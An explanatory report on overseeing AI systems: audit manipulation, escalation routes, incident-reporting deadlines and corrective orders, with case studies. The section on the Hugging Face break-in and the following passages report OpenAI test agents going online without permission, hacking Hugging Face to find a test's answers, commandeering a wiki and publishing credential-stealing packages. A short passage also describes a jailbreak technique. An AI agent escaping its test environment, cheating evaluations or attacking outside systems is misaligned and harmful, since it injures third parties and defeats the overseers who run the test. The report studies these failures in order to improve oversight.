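Choosing questions more carefully may not make an audit more reliable. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied black-box audits after which a company may change its model, as long as the new model gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. The auditor wants to choose questions that limit how much the gap in approval rates between two groups could then change. They proved that if the model is flexible enough to fit any set of data, no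 method of choosing questions does better than picking them at random, because the model's answer to one question places no limit on its answers to others. Real models are less flexible than that, but in their experiments the more flexible ones were also harder to audit reliably. They argue that regulators need more than black-box access.

Knowing some of the right answers in advance helps an auditor check whether the data supplied are true. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) analyses this approach for a company that might answer an auditor differently from its users. A benefits overseer could collect claims that tribunals have already decided and put them to the system. If the answers differ from the tribunals' far more often than a competent system's would, they may not be the answers that claimants get. Tribunal cases are unusually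 difficult, however, so the overseer should add some ordinary claims that its own experts have decided.

The overseer must keep these cases secret, because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that the method gives no protection if the company knows what the auditor will compare its answers with. Even when the cases are secret, a company can sometimes hide unequal treatment. The researchers ran experiments on US census data and photographs of celebrities, with up to 5,000 test cases. In one of the four set-ups they show, a large enough sample left almost no room to hide unequal treatment. In the other three, some unequal treatment stayed undetectable however many cases the auditor used. When even honest companies' systems make many mistakes, an auditor has to tolerate more wrong answers before suspecting manipulation.

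Cryptographic proofs could eventually let a company show that its answers come from the model it claims to use, without revealing that model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that such methods need the company's cooperation, are technically restrictive and are not yet widely used.

### What checking costs and when it is worth it

Comparing public data takes little work. Three researchers analysed the 353 million social media records from files that anyone can download. Reading individual cases takes much more. If a benefits file takes half an hour to check, 1,000 files take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's time. A second reading may still be worthwhile, as state auditors showed when they re-examined New York City's checks on hiring tools.

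The organisation has to find the files, remove details that the overseer does not need and answer the overseer's questions. Its claimants lose some privacy, because more people read about their incomes and households. The organisation may also face false alarms. If an overseer checks 20 accurate figures separately, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one looks wrong. A stricter threshold reduces that risk, but Burnat and Davidson found that it can delay detection. The overseer should therefore ask about a first mismatch and check a fresh sample before it accuses anyone.

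Checking is most worthwhile when a wrong figure could hide serious harm or lead the overseer to a decision that is hard to undo. In the benefits example, the 5-point misstatement hides 500 refusals a month among 10,000 claimants. Checking 1,000 files takes 500 hours, or about one hour per hidden refusal, counting only the first month. For a scooter company's monthly ride totals, an automatic check for gaps and impossible values is usually enough.

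Overseers can run automatic checks and reconciliation on everything they receive, and reserve file reviews and artificial accounts for serious risks and unexplained mismatches. They should also spend part of the budget on closer checks of randomly chosen data that look fine, because two reports that leave out the same cases will still match.

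## How a warning becomes a binding decision

Suppose the overseer has confirmed the benefits agency's March figures, which show that refusals among people with irregular earnings rose from 20 to 50 per cent after the update. The analyst who found this can't order the agency to act, so the concern has to reach someone who can. An escalation route is the set path the concern follows to reach that person, and a complete route has five parts.

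| Part | In the benefits example | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A group's refusal rate rises by more than 10 points in a week | Staff argue over whether the matter is serious enough |
| Named recipient | The overseer's duty officer | The warning sits in a shared mailbox |
| Deadline | An answer within two working days | The matter waits behind easier work |
| Decision-maker with authority | The head of enforcement, who can suspend the update | Officials can only pass the warning on |
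| Default | The agency goes back to the earlier version if nobody has decided in time | The fault continues for as long as nobody answers |

If a system keeps running until somebody decides how to act on a warning, its operator benefits from delay. Stopping the system automatically avoids this, but a false alarm can then do harm. Going back to version 4.1 would cause the agency little disruption, while switching the whole system off could hold up thousands of payments. A sensible default while a decision is pending is therefore the least disruptive step that stops the suspected harm.

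### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave the best-known account of escalation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which presents enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion, and most cases end there. If a firm refuses to cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the tip, loss of the licence. The regulator moves back down when the firm puts things right.

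The severe sanctions are there mainly to make the mild ones work. A firm that receives a warning letter can compare the cost of obeying it with the likely cost of ignoring it:

comply if: cost of the fix < chance of escalation × cost of the sanction

Suppose fixing a fault would cost a firm €2 million and a suspension would cost it €20 million. If the firm sees a 5 per cent chance that ignoring a warning letter leads to a suspension, the expected cost of ignoring it is €1 million, which is cheaper than the fix. At 20 per cent the expected cost is €4 million, so the letter is enough. A regulator that has only letters and suspensions will struggle to make the risk seem that high, because firms are unlikely to believe it would suspend an important system over a minor fault. Intermediate sanctions give it threats that it could plausibly carry out.

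The European Commission has used this approach with model providers. On 11 September 2026, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. It had held the power for less than six weeks and had never used it, so the companies had little basis for judging how serious the threat was.

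The main criticism is that climbing the pyramid takes time and repeated dealings with the same firm. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), argued that a regulator facing a potentially catastrophic risk may have to go straight to the upper layers. They also pointed out that firms may respond more to competitors or to their own culture than to a regulator. In the benefits example, two successive letters, each with 30 days to answer, would allow 6,000 wrongful refusals before the first sanction. Ayres and Braithwaite meant starting low as a presumption, so a regulator can accept the pyramid and still skip layers, but it must decide in advance which triggers justify doing so.

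### Incident reports and their deadlines

AI laws rely heavily on the incident report, a notice that a company sends to an authority after something has gone wrong.

| Law | From and to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Provider to the market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise |
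| AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Provider to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer to the state | 72 hours |

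The Article 73 periods are maximums. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first. The software company ilert points out that a provider therefore does not have to finish its investigation before reporting. A deployer that notices a serious incident must tell the provider immediately.

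The authority must in turn take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. It must also notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should let authorities spot harmful patterns. Authorities will receive few reports for now because lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that Article 55 of the EU AI Act is already enforceable but sets no fixed period for reporting serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines. These are 2, 5, 10 or 15 days depending on the harm, with updates every four weeks, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law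 firm act legal. The five-day limit applies to serious cybersecurity breaches.

New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours (FoxxeLabs, *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*). That looks strict compared with California's 15 days (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026), but both states use the same definition of a reportable incident, which excludes much of what a regulator would want to know about.

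### Events that nobody has to report

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. For example, a developer has to report a foreign state's theft of its model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer therefore has to assess how dangerous an event was before it knows whether it must report it, although reports are largely meant to help the authorities make that assessment.

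The EU's definition of a serious incident has a different weakness, which is that it may leave out some cyberattacks. It covers incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems and then reused it for models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, says that "property" seems to mean physical objects, so an AI that breaks into a company's computers might cause no reportable harm. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

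Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, looked for such gaps systematically. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten documented cases. Five cases called for escalation, two for a lower-level alert, and three for neither. They then compared their criteria with the AI Act and SB 53 and found three things missing.

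Both laws assess incidents one at a time, which can understate the severity of related incidents. At its peak, the image generator in xAI's Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. A single image might rate as moderately severe, but together the images were among the worst cases in the sample. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires financial firms to combine IT incidents that share a root cause. A similar rule would count 3,000 wrongful refusals at the benefits agency as one large incident.

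No binding AI law requires companies to report near misses. In one of the ten cases, security researchers opened an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm followed, but a criminal could have found the same database. Aviation authorities investigate near misses without assigning blame, which makes people more willing to report them.

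**Irreversible harm.** Neither law treats irreversibility as a separate reason to act faster, although Article 73's two-day limit covers irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Gomez and colleagues would ask whether anyone can still contain the harm, regain control, restore the technical systems and repair the effects on society. Nobody can recall leaked model weights, so a decision that takes a month may come too late to have any effect.

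The scoring is less reliable than the legal comparison. The sample is small, and the paper acknowledges that other assessors might judge the cases differently. It classes the Grok images as severe enough to escalate but also reports that they did not reach the required severity in any single category of harm. The three gaps don't depend on these scores, because anyone can check the gaps against the legal texts. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps in laws and policies across twenty jurisdictions, though the two papers share authors.

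Measurable criteria would help as well. Before an authority can use "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as a trigger, someone has to work out which obligations count and what a breach would look like in the data. DORA's criteria are much easier to apply. They include whether an incident affects more than 10 per cent of a firm's users, lasts over 24 hours or reaches two or more member states.

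### Complaints and whistleblowers

People affected by a system often notice harm that its provider has missed or kept quiet about. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article sets no deadline for an answer and does not require the authority to investigate each one.

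In August 2026 the Commission opened three channels of its own, according to 高:

- a public complaint tool for systems that the AI Office supervises
- a channel for firms that build on someone else's general-purpose model
- a confidential tool for people who work with AI providers and want to report a breach

The second channel is for a firm that cannot get information from its supplier. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* notes that such firms may depend on the model's provider for the information they need to comply with the Act. The software company behind the benefits tool could use this channel if it could not find out why the underlying model had started to misread payslips.

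Complainants usually know the harm but not its cause, and their complaints may never reach the right office, as a test in New York found. Employees are better placed to see a cause before any harm occurs, but they risk their jobs by reporting it. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of the Act, requires national authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. If no appropriate action follows, the employee can go public and keep legal protection, which gives the authority a strong reason to act.

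California's SB 53 protects employees who have "reasonable cause" for their concerns, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025). Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. These protections cover only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who discover a problem have to rely on general employment law.

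### Thresholds in monitoring data

Some harms have no single event to report. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Treating this as an incident would keep an authority permanently on alert, but ignoring it would mean missing a serious risk. Gomez and colleagues borrow a solution from banks, which expect a certain level of fraud and escalate when losses exceed it. Under this approach, an abnormal change in the rate of harm would trigger escalation.

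The benefits example shows how to set one. About 333 people with irregular earnings apply each day, and the system normally refuses 20 per cent of them, or 67. Chance alone makes the daily number vary, with a standard deviation of:

√(333 × 0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 7.3

A common alert threshold is three standard deviations above normal, which here is 67 + 22 = 89 refusals a day. There were about 167 on the first day after the update, so the alert would have gone off that evening. Chance alone would cause a false alarm about once every two years. If the overseer watched 50 groups this way, it would get a false alarm about every 15 days, which a duty officer can handle.

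This method works less well for slow changes. If refusals rise by one percentage point a month and the software keeps recalculating what is normal, no day will look unusual. The overseer should therefore also compare each month with a fixed baseline that it chooses itself. Gomez and colleagues warn that if each company sets its own baseline, nobody can compare the results.

### Three routes through the EU system

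**From one country to the rest.** Articles 79 and 81 of the AI Act set out what happens when a national authority finds a dangerous system:

1. The authority evaluates the system and, if it breaks the rules, requires the operator to correct it within at most 15 working days.
2. If the problem extends beyond its own country, it informs the Commission and the other member states.
3. If the operator does not comply, the authority restricts or bans the system provisionally in its own market and notifies the others.
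4. The other states and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the system involves a banned practice.
5. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other states must take appropriate steps too.
6. If somebody objects, the Commission decides within six months of the notification, or 60 days for a banned practice. Its decision applies everywhere.

Step 5 is a well-designed default because protection extends to the whole Union if no one objects. But an objection can leave a system banned in one country and running in another for six months. If the system makes 100 wrongful decisions a day in the second country, it would make about 18,000 there alone in that time.

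If the AI Office supervises the system, the national authority can ask it to assess the matter under Article 75a. The article itself sets no deadline for a reply and does not say what happens if the Office declines. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents make the division between national and EU supervision less clear and may delay action, since officials must first decide who is responsible for the case. Money should be less of an obstacle, because the Office can recover the full cost of its enforcement work from an operator that has broken the rules.

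Under Article 90, the Scientific Panel can send the Commission a qualified alert warning of a concrete risk or stating that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must identify the provider and give facts and reasons. The Commission informs the AI Board, but the article sets no deadline and does not require the Commission to act, so the panel's influence depends on whether its reasons persuade the Commission.

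| Route | Who decides | Deadline | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to country | The first authority, then the Commission if there is an objection | 3 months to object, 6 to decide | The measure stands and spreads |
| National authority to AI Office | AI Office | None in Article 75a | Article 75a sets no default |
| Scientific Panel to Commission | Commission | None | Article 90 sets no default |

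For general-purpose models, the last stage is Article 93, under which the Commission can request that a provider meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. It can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Cornelißen explains that the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding. Article 75b, in *Chapter IX* of the amended EU AI Act, separately covers commitments for AI systems.

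Commitments can spare both sides a long dispute, because a provider has little reason to go to court over a remedy it proposed. Its engineers also know what is feasible. But the provider will tend to offer the cheapest remedy it thinks the Commission will accept. To judge whether an offer is adequate, the Commission therefore needs its own evidence about the risk before the dialogue begins.

### Review boards that can only advise

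Many companies and public bodies have a board that reviews sensitive uses of data or AI. A board's value depends largely on whether its advice reaches someone who can stop a project, and whether that person has to respond to it.

West Midlands Police, one of England's largest forces, and the elected commissioner who oversees it set up a data ethics committee in 2019. Its independent members examine the force's data projects, including predictive tools, and publish their papers and minutes. They advise the chief constable and the commissioner directly, but no law obliges the chief constable to follow their advice.

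In 2020 the committee considered a tool meant to predict who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife. The developers had believed it was up to 75 per cent accurate, but after they corrected a coding error, its accuracy in the West Midlands fell below 20 per cent. The committee unanimously refused to support further work on the tool in that form, and development stopped. This shows that such a committee can put a clear refusal on the public record. It is weaker evidence that one can stop a project the police still want, because the error had already removed the reason for pursuing this one.

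Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, has somewhat more power. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, and Meta must respond publicly within 60 days to its non-binding policy recommendations. Public bodies could adopt the same duty to respond without giving their boards a veto, since it takes little effort and makes advice harder to ignore quietly.

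OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to management, and its board's Safety and Security Committee can delay the release of a model. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls and would take its completed review to both bodies. A board committee like this can act early only if staff pass early warnings up to it.

Governments have created bodies to test AI models, but Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its own findings. A body without that power needs a set procedure for sending its findings to a regulator, which should have to reply by a deadline.

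### The Hugging Face break-in as a timeline

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early warnings. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published in August cover the middle of the timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned or did what | Route |
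|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees test agents going online without permission | Staff observation |
| 27 June | On-call staff look into suspicious activity and let the test continue | Automatic alert |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects an intrusion | Its own monitoring |
| 16 July | Hugging Face informs the public and law enforcement, without knowing whose AI was responsible | Blog post and report to law enforcement |
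| 17 July | OpenAI asks whether the intrusion affected its own data | Customer enquiry |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices unusual activity but does not connect it with Hugging Face | Automatic alert |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the link; OpenAI stops the test | Direct contact |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Blog post |
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin | Law |
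| Week of 24 August | The AI Office sends its first information requests; Alabama's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI | Formal demands |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | Public report |

OpenAI's process failed at the decision stage. On 27 June, an alert reached people who could have stopped the test, but they judged that they did not need to. The next alert in the timeline came 22 days later. OpenAI later wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The on-call staff would not have had to make that judgement if a rule had required any escape from a test environment to pause the test until a senior person approved its restart.

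Outsiders have not fully examined that decision. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of what staff knew in May and June therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

Hugging Face, the victim, told the public about the break-in but had no legal power to find out who was behind it. The link emerged four days later because both companies were investigating and shared their findings. If Hugging Face had had weaker monitoring or kept quiet to protect its reputation, the connection might have taken much longer to find.

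It is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to tell anyone. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the US state laws arguably did not. In the EU, the difficulty is again the exemption for work before release, because an unreleased internal model did most of the hacking. Constantin (2026) also raises this problem in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Herbosch argues that the incident was reportable anyway because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, took part in it.

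Herbosch writes that OpenAI informed the AI Office, but he gives no date. Benifei says the EU learned of the break-in from the blog post, so the report may have come after it. The code of practice gives providers five days to report a cybersecurity breach, starting when they learn that their model was involved. That would have made the report due by 25 July. Because the five days start only then, the deadline could not have helped in June, when OpenAI had a warning but no known victim.

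The authorities moved more slowly than the companies. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment. The AI Office could not compel anything until 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. Several US states asked OpenAI to preserve documents, and California sued in November. OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the internal model by 25 July. The Commission said that by early December it had sent only information requests, so OpenAI itself made the decisions that stopped the test and the model.

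Two earlier incidents came to light only in September. In one of them, in May, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that the Commission had received an incident report about it, but Regnier would not say when it arrived. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the code's deadlines do not cover that kind of event.

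Also in May, agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on that incident, according to Euractiv. Neither event caused great harm on its own. But if OpenAI had been required to report both promptly, and someone at the AI Office had been responsible for reviewing the reports together, the Office would have known weeks before the July break-in that the company's agents were getting out of its control.

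## Orders to change, suspend or withdraw a running system

OpenAI stopped its own test and model in July 2026, so no authority had to order it to. When an operator does nothing or too little, an oversight body needs a corrective order, a binding instruction to change, restrict, suspend, withdraw or recall a system. Each law sets its own conditions for such an order, so those below are only examples.

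| Order | What the operator must do | Example of a legal test | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a fault | Correct the code, data or settings and release a new version | The system breaks the AI Act | At most 15 working days |
| Limit a use | Block some users, places or functions, or cap the number of cases | The system seems to break EU data protection law | Hours to days |
| Roll back | Reinstall an earlier version with its old settings | Usually the same as for a fix | Minutes if the operator kept that version, otherwise weeks |
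| Suspend | Switch off access but keep the system and its records | Driverless cars are unsafe for the public (California) | Same day |
| Withdraw | Stop new sales, downloads and sign-ups | The system breaks the AI Act | Days |
| Recall | Disable or retrieve copies that customers already have | The system breaks the AI Act | Hours for a hosted system, perhaps never for downloaded copies |
| Delete | Erase the model, its backups and anything built from it | The company built it with data it used deceptively (US) | Months after the order, often years after the harm |

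To stop existing customers from using a system, an authority needs to have it recalled, not just withdrawn. If a hiring tool is only withdrawn in May, employers who bought it in April can keep ranking applicants with it.

Rollback is often the quickest remedy for a bad update, but it is not always possible. The benefits agency could reinstall version 4.1 in minutes if it had kept a copy and the payroll data still came in the old format. If the tool runs on a language model, the model's provider may have retired the earlier version. Rollback also does not correct past decisions, so the order should require the agency to reopen the claims that version 4.2 wrongly refused. An order to suspend should come with an order to keep data, because a hasty shutdown can destroy evidence.

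### What national authorities in the EU can order

According to *Article 79* in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, a national market surveillance authority can allow at most 15 working days for correcting, withdrawing or recalling a system, or less if the law on that type of product sets a shorter limit.

Article 79 also applies the procedural rights in Regulation 2019/1020, the product-safety enforcement law. The operator normally gets at least 10 working days to comment before the authority adopts a measure. With the 15 working days for compliance, the process can take five weeks, during which the system in the invented benefits case would make 3,500 wrongful decisions. In an urgent case, the authority can act first and hear the operator as soon as possible afterwards.

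Authorities have few grounds yet for using these powers, as with their powers to inspect. An authority that restricts a system must tell other member states what kind of breach it found, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* lists four kinds: a banned practice, a high-risk system that fails its requirements, a shortcoming in technical standards, and a breach of the disclosure rules for technologies such as chatbots and deepfakes. Until the high-risk requirements begin to apply, an authority can act against a chatbot that poses as a human but has almost no ground under the Act for correcting a biased hiring tool.

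Once those requirements apply, an authority will also be able to act against a high-risk system that meets all of them. The European Commission's *Article 82* says the authority must require the operator to remove a remaining risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. Without this power, a provider could respond to every complaint by pointing to a certificate, even though standards lag behind the systems they cover.

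The AI Office has the same powers over the systems it supervises. Article 75a of the amended Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also gives it the remedies listed in Regulation 2019/1020. These include destroying a product or making it inoperable, which is the closest EU product law comes to an order to delete an AI system.

### Measures against general-purpose models

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can "request" that a provider comply, reduce risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that refuses risks a fine, so the request works as an order. *Article 93* sets no deadline for these measures.

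Oddly, the Commission must evaluate a model before it can ask for a safety fix, but the article sets no such condition for a recall. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a recall, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. The power to request compliance covers only Articles 53 and 54, on documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. It does not cover Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. If a provider neglected those duties, the Commission would have to evaluate the model, go straight to a restriction or recall, or impose a fine.

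For emergencies, the Implementing Regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026 adds interim measures. Article 5(3) lets the Commission order them before it opens formal proceedings, on two conditions:

- The matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.
- There is a prima facie infringement, meaning that on first sight the evidence points to a breach, though nobody has finished investigating it.

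The measures can include keeping a model off the market, and the article sets no maximum duration. Providers also have the hearing rights in Regulation 2019/1020, according to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, so in an urgent case the Commission could act before hearing the provider.

A provider might challenge the power itself. The Act authorised the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that lead to fines, but doesn't mention interim measures against models. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the Regulation only governs the timing. No court has ruled on this.

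By early December 2026 the Commission had sent only information requests and had not used Article 93 or interim measures. No national authority appears to have announced an Article 79 order.

Even a recall would not have ended the Hugging Face break-in. The measures in Article 93 control whether a model is on the market, but an unreleased model running on OpenAI's own computers did most of the hacking. The Commission could have withdrawn OpenAI's released models from European customers without stopping the test.

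### Cruise: a permit suspended in a day

Regulators elsewhere have shut down systems already in use, mostly with powers that legislators wrote for other purposes. California is an exception because it has had permit rules for driverless cars for years.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that on 3 October Cruise showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

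On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service, immediately and with no end date. State regulations allow this if the vehicles are unsafe for public operation or if the manufacturer has misrepresented safety information, and the DMV cited both. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Cruise hired a law firm, which later concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video, that internet problems had probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging aloud.

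The order worked within hours because Cruise owned and ran every car. Two days later the company stopped driverless service in other states too, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaved after a crash. Cruise never regained its California driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

The DMV had earlier taken a milder measure. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, it asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet, and Cruise agreed. Halving a fleet roughly halves the expected number of crashes, but each remaining car still had the software that would make one of them try to pull over in October.

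### ChatGPT in Italy: four weeks offline

On 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault exposed some ChatGPT users' data, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority acted under Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which lets regulators ban processing temporarily or permanently. It saw no legal basis for using personal data to train the model and objected that OpenAI did not tell people about that use or check users' ages.

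OpenAI blocked users in Italy the next day. On 11 April the authority published a list of conditions, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI added a privacy notice, an age check and a form for people to object to the use of their data in training, and restored the service on 28 April. The authority kept investigating and fined OpenAI in December 2024. OpenAI contested the fine.

The published conditions are the best part of this case, because OpenAI knew exactly what would end the ban. The order had less effect on the model itself. OpenAI did not retrain it, so whatever the model had learned from Italians' data remained in it.

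Some people also got around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared software developers in Italy with those in other European countries. Italian developers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing blocks rose. Both the disruption the block caused and its effectiveness may therefore have faded within days, at least for people with technical skills.

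### Deleting models in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made several companies delete models as well as the data used to build them. It usually relies on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The reasoning is that a company should not keep the benefit of data it had no right to use.

Everalbum, a photo storage app, introduced face recognition in 2017. The FTC alleged that it had switched the feature on for most users without asking, kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology. A settlement made final in May 2021 gave the company 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those photos. In 2023 the FTC reached a similar settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as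 shoplifters. Rite Aid, which had stopped using the system in 2020, had to delete the images and the algorithms built from them, and may not use such systems for surveillance for five years.

Deletion therefore comes too late to protect the people first affected. It works better as a deterrent, because a company that trains on data it has no right to use risks losing the model as well as the data. The company usually has to erase the whole model and train a new one on lawful data, because nobody can yet reliably remove one person's photos from a trained neural network. Retraining may take days for a small face recognition model, but it could cost many millions of dollars for a frontier language model, and a regulator might hesitate to order that over a small share of the training data.

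### Anthropic: two models offline by midnight

The fastest of these orders came under export control law. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two were the same underlying model. The public used Fable, which had extra safeguards against misuse for hacking, while a limited group used Mythos, which lacked some of those safeguards.

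The letter barred foreign nationals in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from accessing either model. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, it could not reliably screen users by nationality. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that both models were off worldwide by midnight, less than seven hours after the letter arrived.

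Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, and Just Security notes that the department has often done this for chips bound for China. This power was a poor fit for a chatbot. One rule the letter cited covers military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the Harvard Law Review found that the letter named no such use and applied to all foreigners. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

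The facts are disputed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak" (a way round the safeguards), which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said it had seen this technique find only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports reactions ranging from suspicion that the administration was punishing a company it had already quarrelled with to the view that Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its model was. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders must rely mostly on Anthropic's account of how weak it was.

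The department relaxed the order in steps. On 26 June it let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos again (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and MeriTalk reports that Fable was due back worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to screen requests, and it blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Researchers at a Commerce Department centre tested the classifier, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. According to DW, the department may reimpose the controls if the company breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

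The outcome suggests that a narrower order could have worked, since the remedy was a better filter. But the filter took more than two weeks, and leaving the models on in the meantime would have been risky if the danger was as serious as officials believed.

| Case | Legal basis | From first sign to order | From order to effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | State permit rules | 22 days after the crash | Same day | Driverless permits never restored |
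| ChatGPT, 2023 | EU data protection law | 10 days after the data leak | 1 day | Restored after four weeks, with changes |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Ban on deceptive practices | About 4 years after the feature began | Up to 90 days | Deletion of the models |
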